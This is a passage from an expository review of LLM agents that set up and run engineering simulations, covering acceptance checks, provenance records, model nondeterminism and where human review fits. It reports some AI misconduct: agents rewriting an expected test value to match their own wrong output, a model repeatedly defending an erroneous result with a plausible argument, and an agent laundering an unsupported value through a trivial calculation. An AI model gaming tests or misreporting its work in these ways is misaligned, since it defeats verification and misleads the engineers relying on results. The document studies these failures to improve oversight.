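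Each time the researcher questioned the behaviour, Claude defended it with the same argument in more detail. It said the reactor had a low Damköhler number, meaning that the reaction is slow compared with the supply of fresh gas. This can explain why the methane fraction hardly changes, but not how the copper could fill up in half a second. The researcher found the errors by checking the equations and code by hand.

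GPT used the same argument for the opposite error. A mistake in its density formula had reduced the reaction almost to zero, and GPT attributed the unchanged methane to a low Damköhler number. The researcher found the mistake by making the copper unrealistically thick, which should have had a visible effect. The low-Damköhler explanation fits both a missing reaction and one that is 200 times too fast, so it is not evidence for either result.

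A hand calculation would have caught the error in the fast version, which covered the copper in half a second. Covering it should take roughly Γ/J_dep, where J_dep is the deposition rate. With Γ = 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ moles per square metre and the rate reported for Claude's corrected model, this is about 90 seconds. Other values in the same paper give 15 to 30 minutes (author's calculation), because nobody had calibrated the reaction rates against this reactor. Half a second is too short by a factor of at least 180 on any of these estimates. A rough estimate can expose an error this large, but it could not confirm the corrected model to within 10%.

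The test that switches off the reactions was part of the plan from the start, but Chiang and He added this estimate only after finding the error. The study therefore doesn't show how well the estimate would work on a new problem.

The published rules made the work easier. The number of prompts in stage 6 fell from 23 to 2 with GPT and from 11 to 4 with Claude, though practice may account for some of the reduction because the same person worked through all the versions. This is one newcomer's experience with one reactor, and the researcher also classified the failures. It shows how such errors can persist, but not how common they are.

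### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

A larger study found similar failures in agents that tested their own work. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) gave agents 17 finite-element programming tasks, a harder extension of FEM-Bench. Six language models attempted each task five times in each of two agent programs. The agents could run their code, write tests and revise their work before submitting it.

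The agents submitted code in 926 of 1,020 attempts, and 249 of those submissions (27%) were wrong. The researchers sorted the failures in the agents' checks into six kinds, and one submission could contain several.

| What went wrong with the checking | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant cases | 73.1% | an agent tested a vibration solver only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted mesh |
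| The agent relied on general properties | 70.3% | an agent took a symmetric stiffness matrix as proof that the formulation was correct |
| Test and code shared an unvalidated assumption or error | 28.5% | both used the same misreading of a material parameter |
| The agent adjusted the test to the result | 12.0% | an agent replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its own wrong output |
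| The agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | an untested edit produced negative accumulated plastic strain, which is impossible |
| The tolerance was too loose | 4.4% | the tolerance exceeded the expected displacement, so an answer of zero would pass |

The shared errors are the hardest to find by adding tests, because each new test can repeat the same misunderstanding. For example, an agent that misreads the beam's supports will also check the sag against the wrong formula.

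Three language models categorized the submissions and agreed completely on 104 of them. A fourth model decided the other 145, so the percentages are approximate. They also cover only wrong submissions, and correct programs may have had equally weak tests.

In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which running the code gave false reassurance. They collected 32 short programs that solve textbook equations and made a faulty copy of each. Gemini 3.7 Flash first judged each program by reading it, and could then run experiments before giving a final verdict.

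One program simulated a wave with a force that should not have been there. Gemini compared saved values with its expected values, found that they matched within its tolerance and reported the program as valid. But the saved values came from the same program, so the comparison could not reveal the extra force.

A check that starts from the intended equation could have revealed it. For waves on a string with fixed ends, the displacement v should satisfy v_tt = c²v_xx, where c is the wave speed and the subscripts mark derivatives in time and space. The energy

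E = ½ ∫ (v_t² + c²v_x²) dx

then stays constant. An extra force f changes it at the rate ∫ f v_t dx, so the energy drifts whenever the force does work on the string (author's example).

Running the programs improved accuracy overall. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, gained 9.3 percentage points. Gemini 3.7 Flash, at its higher reasoning setting, was already right 93% of the time from reading alone and gained 1.9 points.

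A model can correctly judge a program invalid but misidentify what is wrong with it. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed every real defect in 31% of the cases where it correctly called a program invalid. An agent that used such a diagnosis to repair the program would change the wrong line.

### A second agent as inspector

One way to avoid shared errors is to have a different agent write the tests. Hamdi and colleagues tried this with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In one set of runs Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it, and in another they swapped roles. The tester worked from the task description and could run the program but not read its source code. The tester kept its tests from one version to the next, and only it could approve a submission.

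In one task, the coder's program for a rubber-like material matched an exact solution to within about 10⁻¹¹, but that solution covered only uniform stretching. The tester then shifted the whole boundary sideways, which should shift every interior point by the same amount. One interior point moved by a different amount, and the coder traced the error to a wrong derivative. The third version of the program passed all 27 of the tester's checks and the independent evaluation.

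When Astra wrote the code and a separate tester checked it, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%. When each model wrote code alone without running it, the chance was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. The researchers did not test either model as a single agent that could run its code, so some of the gain may come from running and revising the code rather than from the tester. The tester also approved six wrong programs in 85 attempts.

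How well a model writes code is a poor guide to how well it tests code. Fable wrote correct code in a single response 87.1% of the time, more often than any other model, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted correct programs and rejected faulty ones. Astra scored about 82% on both measures.

In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) measured how much an inspector agent helps when it judges code mainly by reading it. Their Creator agent wrote models of how rubber, brain tissue and pig skin resist deformation. An Inspector agent checked each model against nine physical conditions, including that rotating a specimen must not change its stored energy and that an undeformed specimen must carry no stress. The researchers also used ordinary code to test the conditions at many sample deformations.

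| Approved models that passed every numerical test | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Creator alone | 90% | 47% |
| With an Inspector | 95% | 60% |
| With an Inspector that could run the numerical tests | 93% | 83% |

Without an inspector, about one in ten of Opus's models and more than half of Kimi's were physically invalid. Each percentage is based on about 120 models, so Opus's gain from 90% to 95% valid is about six models. The Opus Inspector also raised many false alarms, since 97% of the models it rejected were valid.

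Tacke and colleagues told the Inspector to run the numerical tests only when it was uncertain. Opus usually ran one or two, and it sometimes missed a violation because it was confident and skipped the test. A working system should therefore run every available test each time, however confident the agent is.

A failed test proves that a model is invalid, but a model that passes could still break the rule under deformations that weren't sampled. Even a physically valid model can be inaccurate. The best valid Opus model of brain tissue accounted for only 45% of the variation in the tension measurements.

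### Planted faults and fixed checks

In *CFD Forge*, the language model can propose accepting a result, but fixed code makes the decision by comparing the measurements with stored limits. The researchers tested this by replaying 36 saved simulation states. In 18 of them, they had altered one diagnostic of an accepted run, for example by marking the solver as unfinished.

When the model alone judged whether a run was right, it was given measurements but not the results of the fixed checks. Thirteen of the 18 faults were visible in those measurements, but the model accepted runs with 12 of them in all three repeats, usually because the run had reached its planned end time. *CFD Forge* accepted no faulty runs when it used the fixed checks to decide.

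This comparison is weaker evidence about language models than it appears, because the two versions used different instructions and answer options, and the model was a small, fast one (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite). When the model could see the results of the checks, it never proposed accepting a faulty run, and the code never had to block an acceptance. The code did block two of the model's proposed corrections and change 66 of 142 verdicts, for example from inconclusive to rejected. A simple rule with no language model reached the same verdicts as the full system. The better argument for fixed code is that the decision doesn't need a language model once someone has specified the criteria.

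Fixed checks can have bugs too. One check treated a routine start-up message as a fatal error, and another miscalculated the mass balance where a run had stopped and restarted. Both bugs caused false rejections, but a bug could also make a check accept a bad result.

### Steady drag with a growing side force

Another *CFD Forge* case, a simulation of turbulent flow past a cube on the floor of a channel, shows why the choice of measurement matters. Over the last part of the run, the average drag coefficient was 1.412 and drifted by only 0.075%, within the 2% limit. The flow looked plausible, and the solver reported no problem.

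The sideways force was still growing, however. It swung from side to side, so its average stayed near zero and did not show the growth. Its average magnitude in the second half of the period was 2.10 times that in the first half, above the limit of 1.25, so the run failed the checks.

At that point, the sideways force was only about 0.5% of the drag. If it had kept doubling with each swing, it would have reached 10% of the drag after about four more swings (author's calculation), although the growth was slowing. Someone who needs only a rough average drag might use the run and accept the risk that larger swings would change that average, but the run could not be used to study vibration.

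The researchers chose the limit of 1.25 after seeing the data, which weakens the case as a test of the method. But any limit below 2.10 would have led to the same rejection.

A simulation can also agree with theory before its flow has settled. In one nozzle simulation, the exit conditions were within 0.7% of a simple theory after 1 millisecond, but the flow was still changing. In a settled run of the same nozzle, the exit pressure was 1.83% below the theoretical value. A finer mesh increased the gap to 3.16%, possibly because the theory treats the flow as one-dimensional. A simulation can therefore move away from the theory as it becomes more accurate, so the tolerance has to allow for the theory's simplifications.

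Mass balance needs similar care in a flow that changes with time. When supersonic air met a step in a channel, 16% less mass left than entered, because air was accumulating in front of the step. A check that required equal inflow and outflow would have rejected a correct result. The right comparison includes the stored mass:

change in stored mass + mass out − mass in = 0

Mass balanced to about one part in 10¹⁰. The researchers point out that this shows the solver accounted for all the mass, but not that the solution is accurate.

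### Setting up the acceptance checks

Like the tolerance for a mesh study, the acceptance checks and their thresholds should be set before the run. Even then, an error in an important quantity can go unnoticed if no check covers it. The graphene researcher had set tests for every stage, but none checked the absolute gas speed or the time needed to cover the copper.

A good way to find such gaps is to list the quantities that could ruin the result and check each one against information from outside the simulation. For the reactor, these quantities are the gas flow, the coverage time and the methane fraction with reactions off. The expected values should come from the confirmed request, a published source or an exact solution. If the agent calculates them from its own input file, the check can repeat the file's mistakes.

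| Check | What it can expose | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation of a size or time | wrong units, a misplaced factor, the wrong reference temperature | errors smaller than the uncertainty of the estimate |
| Limiting case, such as no load or no reaction | a term that acts when it should have no effect | errors in the part that is switched off |
| Conservation of mass or energy | leaks, missing flows, unwanted sources | a wrong input that the solver handles consistently |
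| Steadiness of every relevant quantity | a run that stopped too early | changes slower than the period examined, or a steady but wrong answer |
| Independent reference | wrong equations and coding mistakes | errors in conditions the reference does not cover |

The run in which injection never stopped passed its mass balance because the check used the injection rate from the run's own input file, so the run's settings also need to be compared with the original request. A mesh study, for example with the grid convergence index, is needed too, because a run can pass conservation and steadiness checks even when its mesh is too coarse for accurate results.

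Some thresholds follow from the decision the simulation supports, as the tolerance on the mirror's drag did. Others depend on how accurate the reference is. Chiang and He accept a simulated coverage time within a factor of ten of the estimate, which is reasonable when reaction rates are uncertain but would be much too loose for checking the sag of a beam.

After the run, fixed code should compute each quantity from the saved output and apply the thresholds. It should accept the result, reject it, or mark it inconclusive if a value is missing or nobody set a threshold. The agent can investigate a failure and propose a correction, but its explanation should not change the verdict. A sound explanation should lead to a prediction that another run can test. For example, if the reaction is slow compared with the gas supply, doubling the gas flow at the same pressure should hardly change how fast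 graphene grows (author's example).

The checks need testing before anyone relies on them. A team can run them on a case with a known answer and then on copies of it with planted faults, such as an inlet speed four times too high, a missing reaction term or a run stopped halfway. Any check that rejects the correct case needs repair, and any fault that goes undetected needs a new check.

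## Keeping a record from which others can recompute the result

Someone may need to check an accepted result months later, when the agent's session is gone and the engineer who ran it has moved to another project. To retrace and recompute the number, that person needs an audit trail of the saved inputs, versions, outputs, decisions and approvals. Lie and colleagues distinguish the executable state, which is everything needed to rerun the simulation, from the construction history, which shows how the simulation came to be set up that way. The table extends their lists.

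| Executable state | Construction history |
|---|---|
| input files, mesh and scripts | the request and the user's later answers |
| versions of the solver and its libraries | prompts, model responses, model version and date |
| every setting in force, including inherited defaults | documents and examples the agent retrieved |
| random seeds and the code that uses them | assumptions, with values and reasons |
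| commands and number of processors | failed runs and repairs |
| raw output and post-processing scripts | results of checks, and approvals |

Anyone with the executable state of the clamped beam can compute the 1.6 mm result again, but they can't find out whether the user asked for clamps unless they also have the construction history. A reader who has only the history can see what the user wanted but has to rebuild the model, and rebuilt models can differ, as the three reconstructions of JutulGPT's reservoir did.

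Engineers often preserve software in a container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, warns that this is not enough, because a container image does not identify the workflow's parameters, the random seeds, the version of the AI model or the decisions made during the run.

### Thirty wind simulations

In *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether others could recompute an agent's numbers from its finished work. Their UrbanWind-AgentBench contains 200 tasks on wind around buildings, which planners study to judge pedestrian comfort and ventilation. They evaluated agents on 30 OpenFOAM tasks that had independent references. Thirteen concern the incoming wind and other boundary conditions, 16 concern the flow around buildings, and one concerns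 the mesh.

Each task has a contract that lists what to vary, what to hold fixed, the numerical limits and the files to deliver. One of those files, the run manifest, contains the commands, software versions, logs and file hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, so even a one-character edit changes it.

Up to 60 points are for structure, meaning that the files exist, are readable and point to the runs and raw output. The other 40 are for the numbers. In most tasks, a separate program repeats the calculation from the raw output and compares the result with the reference.

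The base agent ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in a plain loop of commands and observations. WindPilot used the same model but added software that turns the contract into a checklist and links each command to the files it produces. Fixed code then checks the files, and a language model assesses whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

| | Base agent | WindPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks scoring at least 60 | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
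| Tasks with any credit for the numbers | 6 | 17 |
| Tasks with full marks | 0 | 3 |
| Mean score | 62.5 | 72.5 |
| Mean number of actions | 130.4 | 104.9 |
| Mean tokens used | 6.29 million | 5.48 million |

The base agent nearly always delivered the right files, but it earned credit for its numerical results in only a fifth of the tasks. Even WindPilot's count of 17 can include incorrect results, because a task can earn partial credit without matching the reference.

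Telling the agent about the contract made little difference. On the 28 tasks with scores for both versions, the mean score was 62.6 without the contract prompts and 62.3 with them. The score rose to 70.5 when the researchers added checks, reviews and limits on long-running commands. They added all of these at once, so the study can't show which helped most.

The fixed checks took about 21 seconds per task. They found 101 distinct errors in ten of the tasks, including 62 missing or unreadable files, 15 mismatches with the raw data and 14 outdated hashes. Four of the errors remained at the final check.

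Most of the improvement came from the tasks on incoming wind and boundary conditions, where the mean score rose from 56.5 to 75.0. For flow around buildings, it rose only from 67.4 to 68.6. The agents attempted each task only once with each setup, and WindPilot's checks recompute some of the same quantities as the scoring program, although the reference values stayed hidden. The study therefore supports the claim that agents can repair a faulty record when software identifies the error more strongly than the claim that their simulations become more accurate.

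### How a number loses its link to the data

In one task, the agent had to save three components of wind velocity at 52 locations and 20 points in time, a total of 3,120 numbers. Under WindPilot it first delivered only 156, because it had dropped the time samples. Nobody can recompute a fluctuation from such a file. Wind speeds of 2, 4 and 6 metres per second have the same average as a steady 4 (author's example). WindPilot compared the size of the delivered array with the required size and reported the mismatch. The agent still had the raw samples, so it could redo the export without rerunning the simulation.

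A correction can also leave records out of date. Another task compared air flow in neutral conditions with two heated cases. WindPilot's fixed checks passed, but its reviewing model found that the heat flow at the ground contradicted the contract. The agent corrected the heat flow and reran all three cases. A second review then found that the manifest did not identify the actual solver runs and that the saved post-processing could not reproduce the reported numbers. The agent relinked the files and added the missing script.

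That task scored 85 points. In a similar task, agreement with the reference is worth 15 points, the same number missing here, so the final numbers could be recomputed but probably did not match the reference (author's inference).

When WindPilot edits a file, it updates the file's hash only if the old hash matched the file before the edit. If it updated every hash, an outdated file would look current.

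The third way to lose the link is to change a condition that should stay fixed. One task compares three values of the ground's roughness length z₀, which are 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2 metres, at the same inlet speed. Over open ground, the wind speed at height z is approximately

u(z) = u₁₀ ln(z/z₀)/ln(10/z₀)

where u₁₀ is the speed at 10 metres. If u₁₀ is 5 metres per second, the speed at a height of 2 metres is 4.1, 3.7 and 2.9 metres per second for the three surfaces. The roughest ground therefore slows the wind by 27% compared with the smoothest. If the agent uses 6 metres per second in the roughest case only, the speed there becomes 3.5 and the reduction appears to be 13% (author's example). Each run is valid and anyone can recompute its result, but the comparison no longer isolates the effect of roughness. To catch this, a program has to read the inlet speed from all three input files.

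### A record for one parameter

For the few parameters that could change a decision, the audit trail needs more than a value in a file. If the user tells the agent that the beam's ends just rest on the wall, the record for that boundary condition could look like this (author's example):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | bending moment at both ends |
| Value | 0 |
| Unit | newton-metres |
| Origin | Assumed, then confirmed by the user |
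| Source passage | request: "held at both ends"; reply: "they just rest on the wall" |
| Chosen by | the agent, after asking the user |
| Effect on the result | sag of 7.9 mm, against 1.6 mm with clamped ends; the limit is 5 mm |
| Approved by | R. Holm, structural engineer, 4 December 2026 |
| File and hash | beam.inp, SHA-256 hash beginning 7c1e09ab |

The agent can fill in the source passage and its reason for the choice. Fixed code should read the value from the input file and compute the hash, because an agent that writes these entries itself can record a value that never reached the solver. If someone later edits the file, its hash no longer matches and the approval no longer covers it.

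Estimating a parameter's effect on the result takes a second run or a hand calculation, so the effect is worth recording only for parameters that might matter. The approver can then see why this entry deserves more attention than, for example, the solver's iteration limit.

DREAMS, the materials system of Wang and colleagues, keeps a similar record for every tool call. The record includes the tool, all its arguments, its output, and the reasons and sources that the agents must give. Each record has a permanent identifier, and agents can add records but not overwrite them.

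### Standards and tools for provenance

Provenance is the history of how a piece of data came about. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard describes it with three kinds of object, as *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) explains. An entity is a piece of data, such as an input file. An activity is something that happens, such as a solver run. An agent, in PROV's broader sense, is any person or program responsible for an activity.

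Named relations connect these objects. For the beam, the chain from the reported number back to the request might be:

1. The sag of 7.9 mm "wasGeneratedBy" a post-processing run.
2. That run "used" the solver's output file.
3. The output file "wasGeneratedBy" a solver run, which "used" the input file.
4. The input file "wasGeneratedBy" the agent's writing step, which "used" the request and the user's reply.

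A program can follow the chain backwards to find the source of a number, or forwards to find every result that a faulty file affected.

PROV has no specific terms for prompts or language models, so PROV-AGENT adds them. Souza and colleagues built it into Flowcept, an open-source system for recording workflows. A programmer marks each tool with a line of code, and Flowcept captures the tool's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the language model captures the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature.

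The demonstration uses a workflow that imitates one under development for metal 3D printing. GPT-4o chooses a control setting for each printed layer, and each decision influences the next. If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, a query can retrieve the prompt and sensor data behind it and list the later decisions that depended on it. The first implementation describes the agent itself only by name and identifier, so a team has to save the versions of the agent's tools separately.

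AiiDA, a tool from computational materials science, both runs calculations and records them, so the record does not depend on an agent to write it. *Novel fast Li-ion conductors for solid-state electrolytes from first-principles* (2026) used it to screen materials for solid-state batteries. For each candidate, AiiDA stored the inputs, the outputs and all the steps between them as one connected graph.

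| Standard or tool | What it covers | What an agent's user still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | a common vocabulary for data, activities and responsibility | software that collects the information |
| PROV-AGENT | prompts, responses, model settings and tool calls, linked to the data | versions of the agent and its tools |
| AiiDA | inputs, outputs and every step of a calculation | prompts and model responses |
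| Workflow Run RO-Crate | a package of a run's history, inputs, outputs and code that different workflow systems can exchange | the context of each model decision |
| MLflow | parameters, metrics and files from machine-learning experiments | links between the simulations and the results |

According to Alnasir, the record of a decision should include the model's version and exact input, any estimate of confidence, the rule that turned the model's output into an action, and the action itself. The order of the runs alone does not show why the agent chose each one.

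### Why the same prompt can produce a different model

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives each possible token i a score zᵢ, and the software then picks one at random with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

As the temperature T approaches zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so many users set T to 0 and expect identical answers.

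The scores themselves can vary, however. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process requests in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the batch size can change the order of the additions. Other customers' requests can therefore affect an answer. Suppose "fixed" scores 12.0001 and "pinned", the engineer's word for a simple support, scores 12.0000. A rounding difference could reverse their order and change the sag from 1.6 to 7.9 mm (author's example).

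*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents, measured how other traffic on a server affects a model's answers. The test sent 20 identical requests at temperature 0 in each of 12 settings. With no other traffic, all 20 answers were identical in every setting. With other traffic, four of the 12 settings produced more than one answer. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, because the seed controls the random choice of tokens, not numerical rounding.

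An organisation that runs its own model can make its output repeatable. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, made the calculation independent of the batch size. A small open model then gave identical output 1,000 times, but the server's throughput fell by about 61.5%.

The provider of a commercial service can change the model without telling users. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that all nine providers it examined offer versioned model names, but only five document how to request a fixed version, and none lets an outsider verify which model is answering. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. *A Guide to Large Language Models in Modeling and Simulation* (Giabbanelli, 2026) points out that gateways offering many models add to the uncertainty, because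 they can send requests for the same model name to companies that run the model differently.

Even a dated model version may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a strong effect found in May 2026 with a dated version of GPT-4o had disappeared in all eight repetitions run in June with the same version. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update, which is plausible but impossible to confirm from outside.

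Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, offer a cheap way to detect such changes. They repeatedly send the letter "x", request one token in reply, and compare the average log probabilities of the possible tokens over time. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In more than four months of monitoring, they found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per model service per year at six of the ten providers they followed. The method works only if the service returns these probabilities, and it doesn't show whether the model or the server software changed.

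Others can recompute a simulation if the team saved the files the agent wrote, because the solver runs from those files and doesn't use a language model. The last digits of the solver's output may still vary, for example with the number of processors, so the team should record how closely a repeated result must agree with the original.

A team can also check how often the agent builds the same simulation from the same request by running it several times and comparing the input files. Before switching to a new model version, the team can test it on saved cases in the same way. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends such tests before adopting any update.

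### What a log can't establish

A log omits choices that nobody considered. A full export of the settings would show an inherited default such as JutulGPT's compressibility, but some omissions appear in neither record. For example, no setting in the shelf-bracket models represents screws pulling out of the wall, so someone who knows how brackets fail has to notice that this failure is missing.

An agent's written reason for a choice is also weak evidence, because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on one it never mentions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes records by origin. The software around the agent captures some events directly, such as a tool call and its output. A person or another model infers some links afterwards. The agent declares the rest, including its reasons.

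To test whether the words "held at both ends" led the agent to choose clamps, someone could change the phrase, run the agent several times and see whether the choice changes. This would show only what influenced the agent. The explanation "The ends are clamped because the request describes them as held" may be right about why the agent chose clamps but wrong about how the ends are supported in the building.

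Unsupported values can still enter a calculation when every value must have a source. While developing DREAMS, Wang and colleagues saw one gain a formally valid record by passing through the calculation x + 0. Their platinum study produced hundreds of linked tool calls, too many for a person to read. A reviewer can instead start from the reported number and follow the links back to the parameters with the largest effect.

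The record is only as trustworthy as the people and programs that can edit it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no mention of tamper protection in the descriptions of the recording systems it reviewed. Anyone who can change both a file and its stored hash can make them match again. A simple precaution is to send the hashes to a second person or organisation when the engineer approves the result.

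## Placing human review

An approval is worth recording only if the reviewer had a decision to make and enough information to make it. When an agent runs a simulation, a person has to decide whether the specification describes the user's real problem, whether the assembled model is worth the solver time, and whether the result is good enough for its intended use. The later someone finds a mistake, the more work the agent has to repeat.

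### Eighteen runs with a stand-in engineer

*MarkovSim* records how often an agent stopped for a human decision and what the reviewer changed. The system uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to operate the finite-element program Abaqus. Before building anything, it asks for approval of the problem specification and then of the modelling plan. It then builds the model one step at a time and asks again if it is uncertain, faces a choice with large consequences or keeps failing the same step.

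The researchers ran the system three times on each of six standard problems, including a plate with a hot spot, a bracket that buckles sideways and a tapered cantilever under gravity. Sixteen of the 18 runs passed, meaning that the requested quantity was within 10% of the published value.

The 18 runs stopped for review 134 times, about seven times each. The reviewer approved the work at 107 of these checkpoints (79.9%) and corrected it at the other 27. Every correction concerned engineering intent, such as the direction of a load or the shape implied by a drawing, rather than the software. The cantilever needed no corrections in its three runs, while the bracket needed three or four every time.

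Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed the work in place of an engineer. It had access to the problem statement, the model, the results, rendered pictures and the scripts, but not the published answers or the building agent's notes on its failures. The researchers chose a stand-in because an engineer might know the published answers and could not review three runs of the same problem independently.

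That makes the scores fairer, but the study did not test human reviewers. An engineer might miss errors that the stand-in found, or catch ones it missed. The study also can't show how long a human review takes. The stand-in started afresh at every checkpoint, so the results don't reflect how a reviewer might tire or come to trust the agent. The stand-in and the agent are both Anthropic models, so they may also miss some of the same errors.

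The finding about the 27 corrections is weaker than it looks, because the stand-in's role was to approve the work or correct its intent, not to correct the software. The agent handled most software faults through its own checks and the solver's error messages. The researchers also ran no version without reviews, so it is unknown how many of the 16 successful runs needed them.

In both failed runs, a fault passed the checks on the step where it occurred. In one, two steps used inconsistent units, and the mismatch surfaced only when the agent extracted the result. Its attempted repair damaged the model so badly that the run ended without an answer. In the other, for the plate with a hot spot, the agent reported a stress of the right size but the wrong sign, and the stand-in approved it. The sign distinguishes tension from compression. A reviewer could have reasoned, without a solver, about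 whether the expanding hot metal should stretch or squeeze the plate at that point (author's suggestion).

### Three places to stop

| Review point | What the reviewer can see | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the agent interprets the request | dimensions, loads, supports, assumed values and the requested output | a few minutes of the user's time | values missing from the list, and modelling choices the agent has yet to make |
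| Before an expensive solve | the whole model, with its loads, supports, materials, mesh and defaults | an analyst's time, and a delay | errors in extracting the result, and physics that doesn't fit the real object |
| Before someone uses the result | the answer, the acceptance checks, the mesh error and the assumption log | an analyst's time, and a rerun if something is wrong | errors that leave the answer plausible |

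The first review works best when it follows a fixed list. The MarkovSim agent checks each request for geometry, connections between parts, materials, loads, supports, body forces such as gravity, initial conditions, units and the required output. It marks its assumptions in bold and prompts the user to confirm them.

To avoid unnecessary questions, the checklist lets the agent infer the supports in standard setups and ignore gravity unless the problem implies it. Ignoring gravity is harmless for the 4-metre steel beam, whose own weight is about 2% of its load (author's estimate for a common I-section). Inferring the supports is riskier, because an agent could easily treat "held at both ends" as a standard setup without asking whether the ends can rotate.

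At the second review, the reviewer can see the steps together for the first time. In the MarkovSim runs, eight faults passed the checks on their own steps and reached the saved model. Two arose from steps that were each correct but conflicted with each other, so no check of a single step could have found them.

Whether to stop before the solve depends on how long the solve takes. If p is the chance that the model contains a serious error, d the chance that the reviewer spots it and T the time a wasted run would take, the review saves on average

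p × d × T

If a setup has a 10% chance of containing an error (p), a review has a 50% chance of catching it (d), and the solve takes six hours, reviewing before the solve saves an average of 18 minutes of waiting (author's example). A ten-minute review is therefore worthwhile if an hour of waiting matters as much as an hour of reviewing. For a beam that solves in a second, the reviewer can look at the model and the result together.

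In the last review, the reviewer can compare the answer with a rough expectation. This would expose a sag of 16 metres but probably not one of 1.6 mm, so the reviewer also needs the confirmed request and the full list of settings. An assumption log alone is not enough, because the log that Lie and colleagues examined omitted the inherited compressibility.

Stopping more often for human review soon uses up the time an agent saves. In the Bangkok tunnel study, seven reviews of just under three minutes each would cancel out the 18 minutes saved on each model (author's calculation).

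### Approving out of habit

People tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, especially if it is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias. The approval rate can't show whether this is happening, because someone who approved every MarkovSim checkpoint without reading anything would have agreed with the stand-in 79.9% of the time, and every time for the cantilever.

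Neither MarkovSim nor the tunnel study measured this bias in engineers, because no person approved anything during the agents' runs.

A team can make it harder for reviewers to approve an agent's choices without thinking by asking questions that have no default answer. A reviewer can simply click yes to "Approve the boundary conditions?" but has to picture the building to answer "If someone stood on the middle of the beam, could its ends tilt?" The software should ask this second question before it shows the agent's choice, and it can ask for a rough estimate of the sag before it shows the result.

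The team can also measure attention by planting faults in some of the models it sends for review, and removing them before the real run. If a reviewer misses a share m of all faults, the chance of catching n in a row is

(1 − m)ⁿ

A reviewer who misses 10% of planted faults has a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row, so a perfect score on 30 is good evidence that the reviewer misses fewer than 10%. A perfect score on 12 is much weaker evidence, because a reviewer who misses 22% would get one about one time in twenty (author's calculation). The planted faults should resemble real ones, such as a load in the wrong direction or a missing surface load.

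Careful review doesn't help if the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise the error, as the newcomer in the graphene study often did. Different questions therefore need to go to different people. A site engineer knows whether the beam rests on the wall but may be unable to judge the turbulence model for an air duct, while an analyst can judge the mesh without knowing how the builder will fix the beam. If nobody involved can judge an important value, the record should list it as unreviewed.

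### An automated audit or a person at each stage

Since people tire and may approve out of habit, some researchers want to remove them from the middle of the process. In the workflow that Duangsano and colleagues propose, the engineer states the problem, confirms the assumed values and returns only to sign off. In between, a separate auditor compares the model with the specification.

The auditor usually makes 18 checks per model and recalculates the project's conventions without using the builders' code. Few people would repeat these checks with equal care on dozens of similar models. The full system takes 2.7 minutes longer per model than the version without a verification agent. The auditor accounts for 55 to 60% of the tokens in the versions with several agents.

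The auditor's copy of the specification is the weak point because an agent transcribes it too. The builder and the auditor could misread the same line, and the auditor's miss rate is still unknown.

Duangsano and colleagues also report the opposing view. In a 2026 review of AI in geotechnical engineering, Sheil and colleagues expect AI to remain a tool with a human in the loop, partly because models may not do the cross-checking that engineers do routinely. Another 2026 review, by Chatterjee and colleagues, describes language models as "intelligent co-pilots rather than autonomous designers". In MarkovSim, which follows this view, an engineer approves the specification and the plan and answers questions during the build.

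However, MarkovSim's reviewer was software, so its results don't settle the matter in favour of human review. The 27 corrections suggest that a second, stronger model can find mistakes in intent, which supports using an independent automated reviewer at least as much as using an engineer.

The two sides agree that a person should confirm the specification and approve the final result, but they disagree about the stages in between. Much of the work in those stages is comparing a model with its specification, which an automated auditor can do item by item. An auditor that only makes this comparison can't tell whether the specification is right, as the tunnels in sand showed. To settle the remaining disagreement, researchers could give the same set of models with planted faults to engineers, to an automated auditor and to both together, then compare the faults missed and the time spent. Until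 then, a sensible compromise is to audit every model automatically and have a person review it before the solve when a wrong answer could do serious harm.

### How influence and consequence set the evidence

Engineering standards already offer a way to decide how much checking a simulation needs. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published such a standard for medical devices, V&V 40, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018). Under it, the evidence for a model should be in proportion to how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.

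The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) builds on V&V 40 in its final guidance for manufacturers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). In a webinar of the same title, the FDA (2024) explains the steps:

1. State the question of interest, which must be about the real world and as precise as possible. "Will the beam sag more than 5 mm under full load?" is better than "Is the beam safe?"
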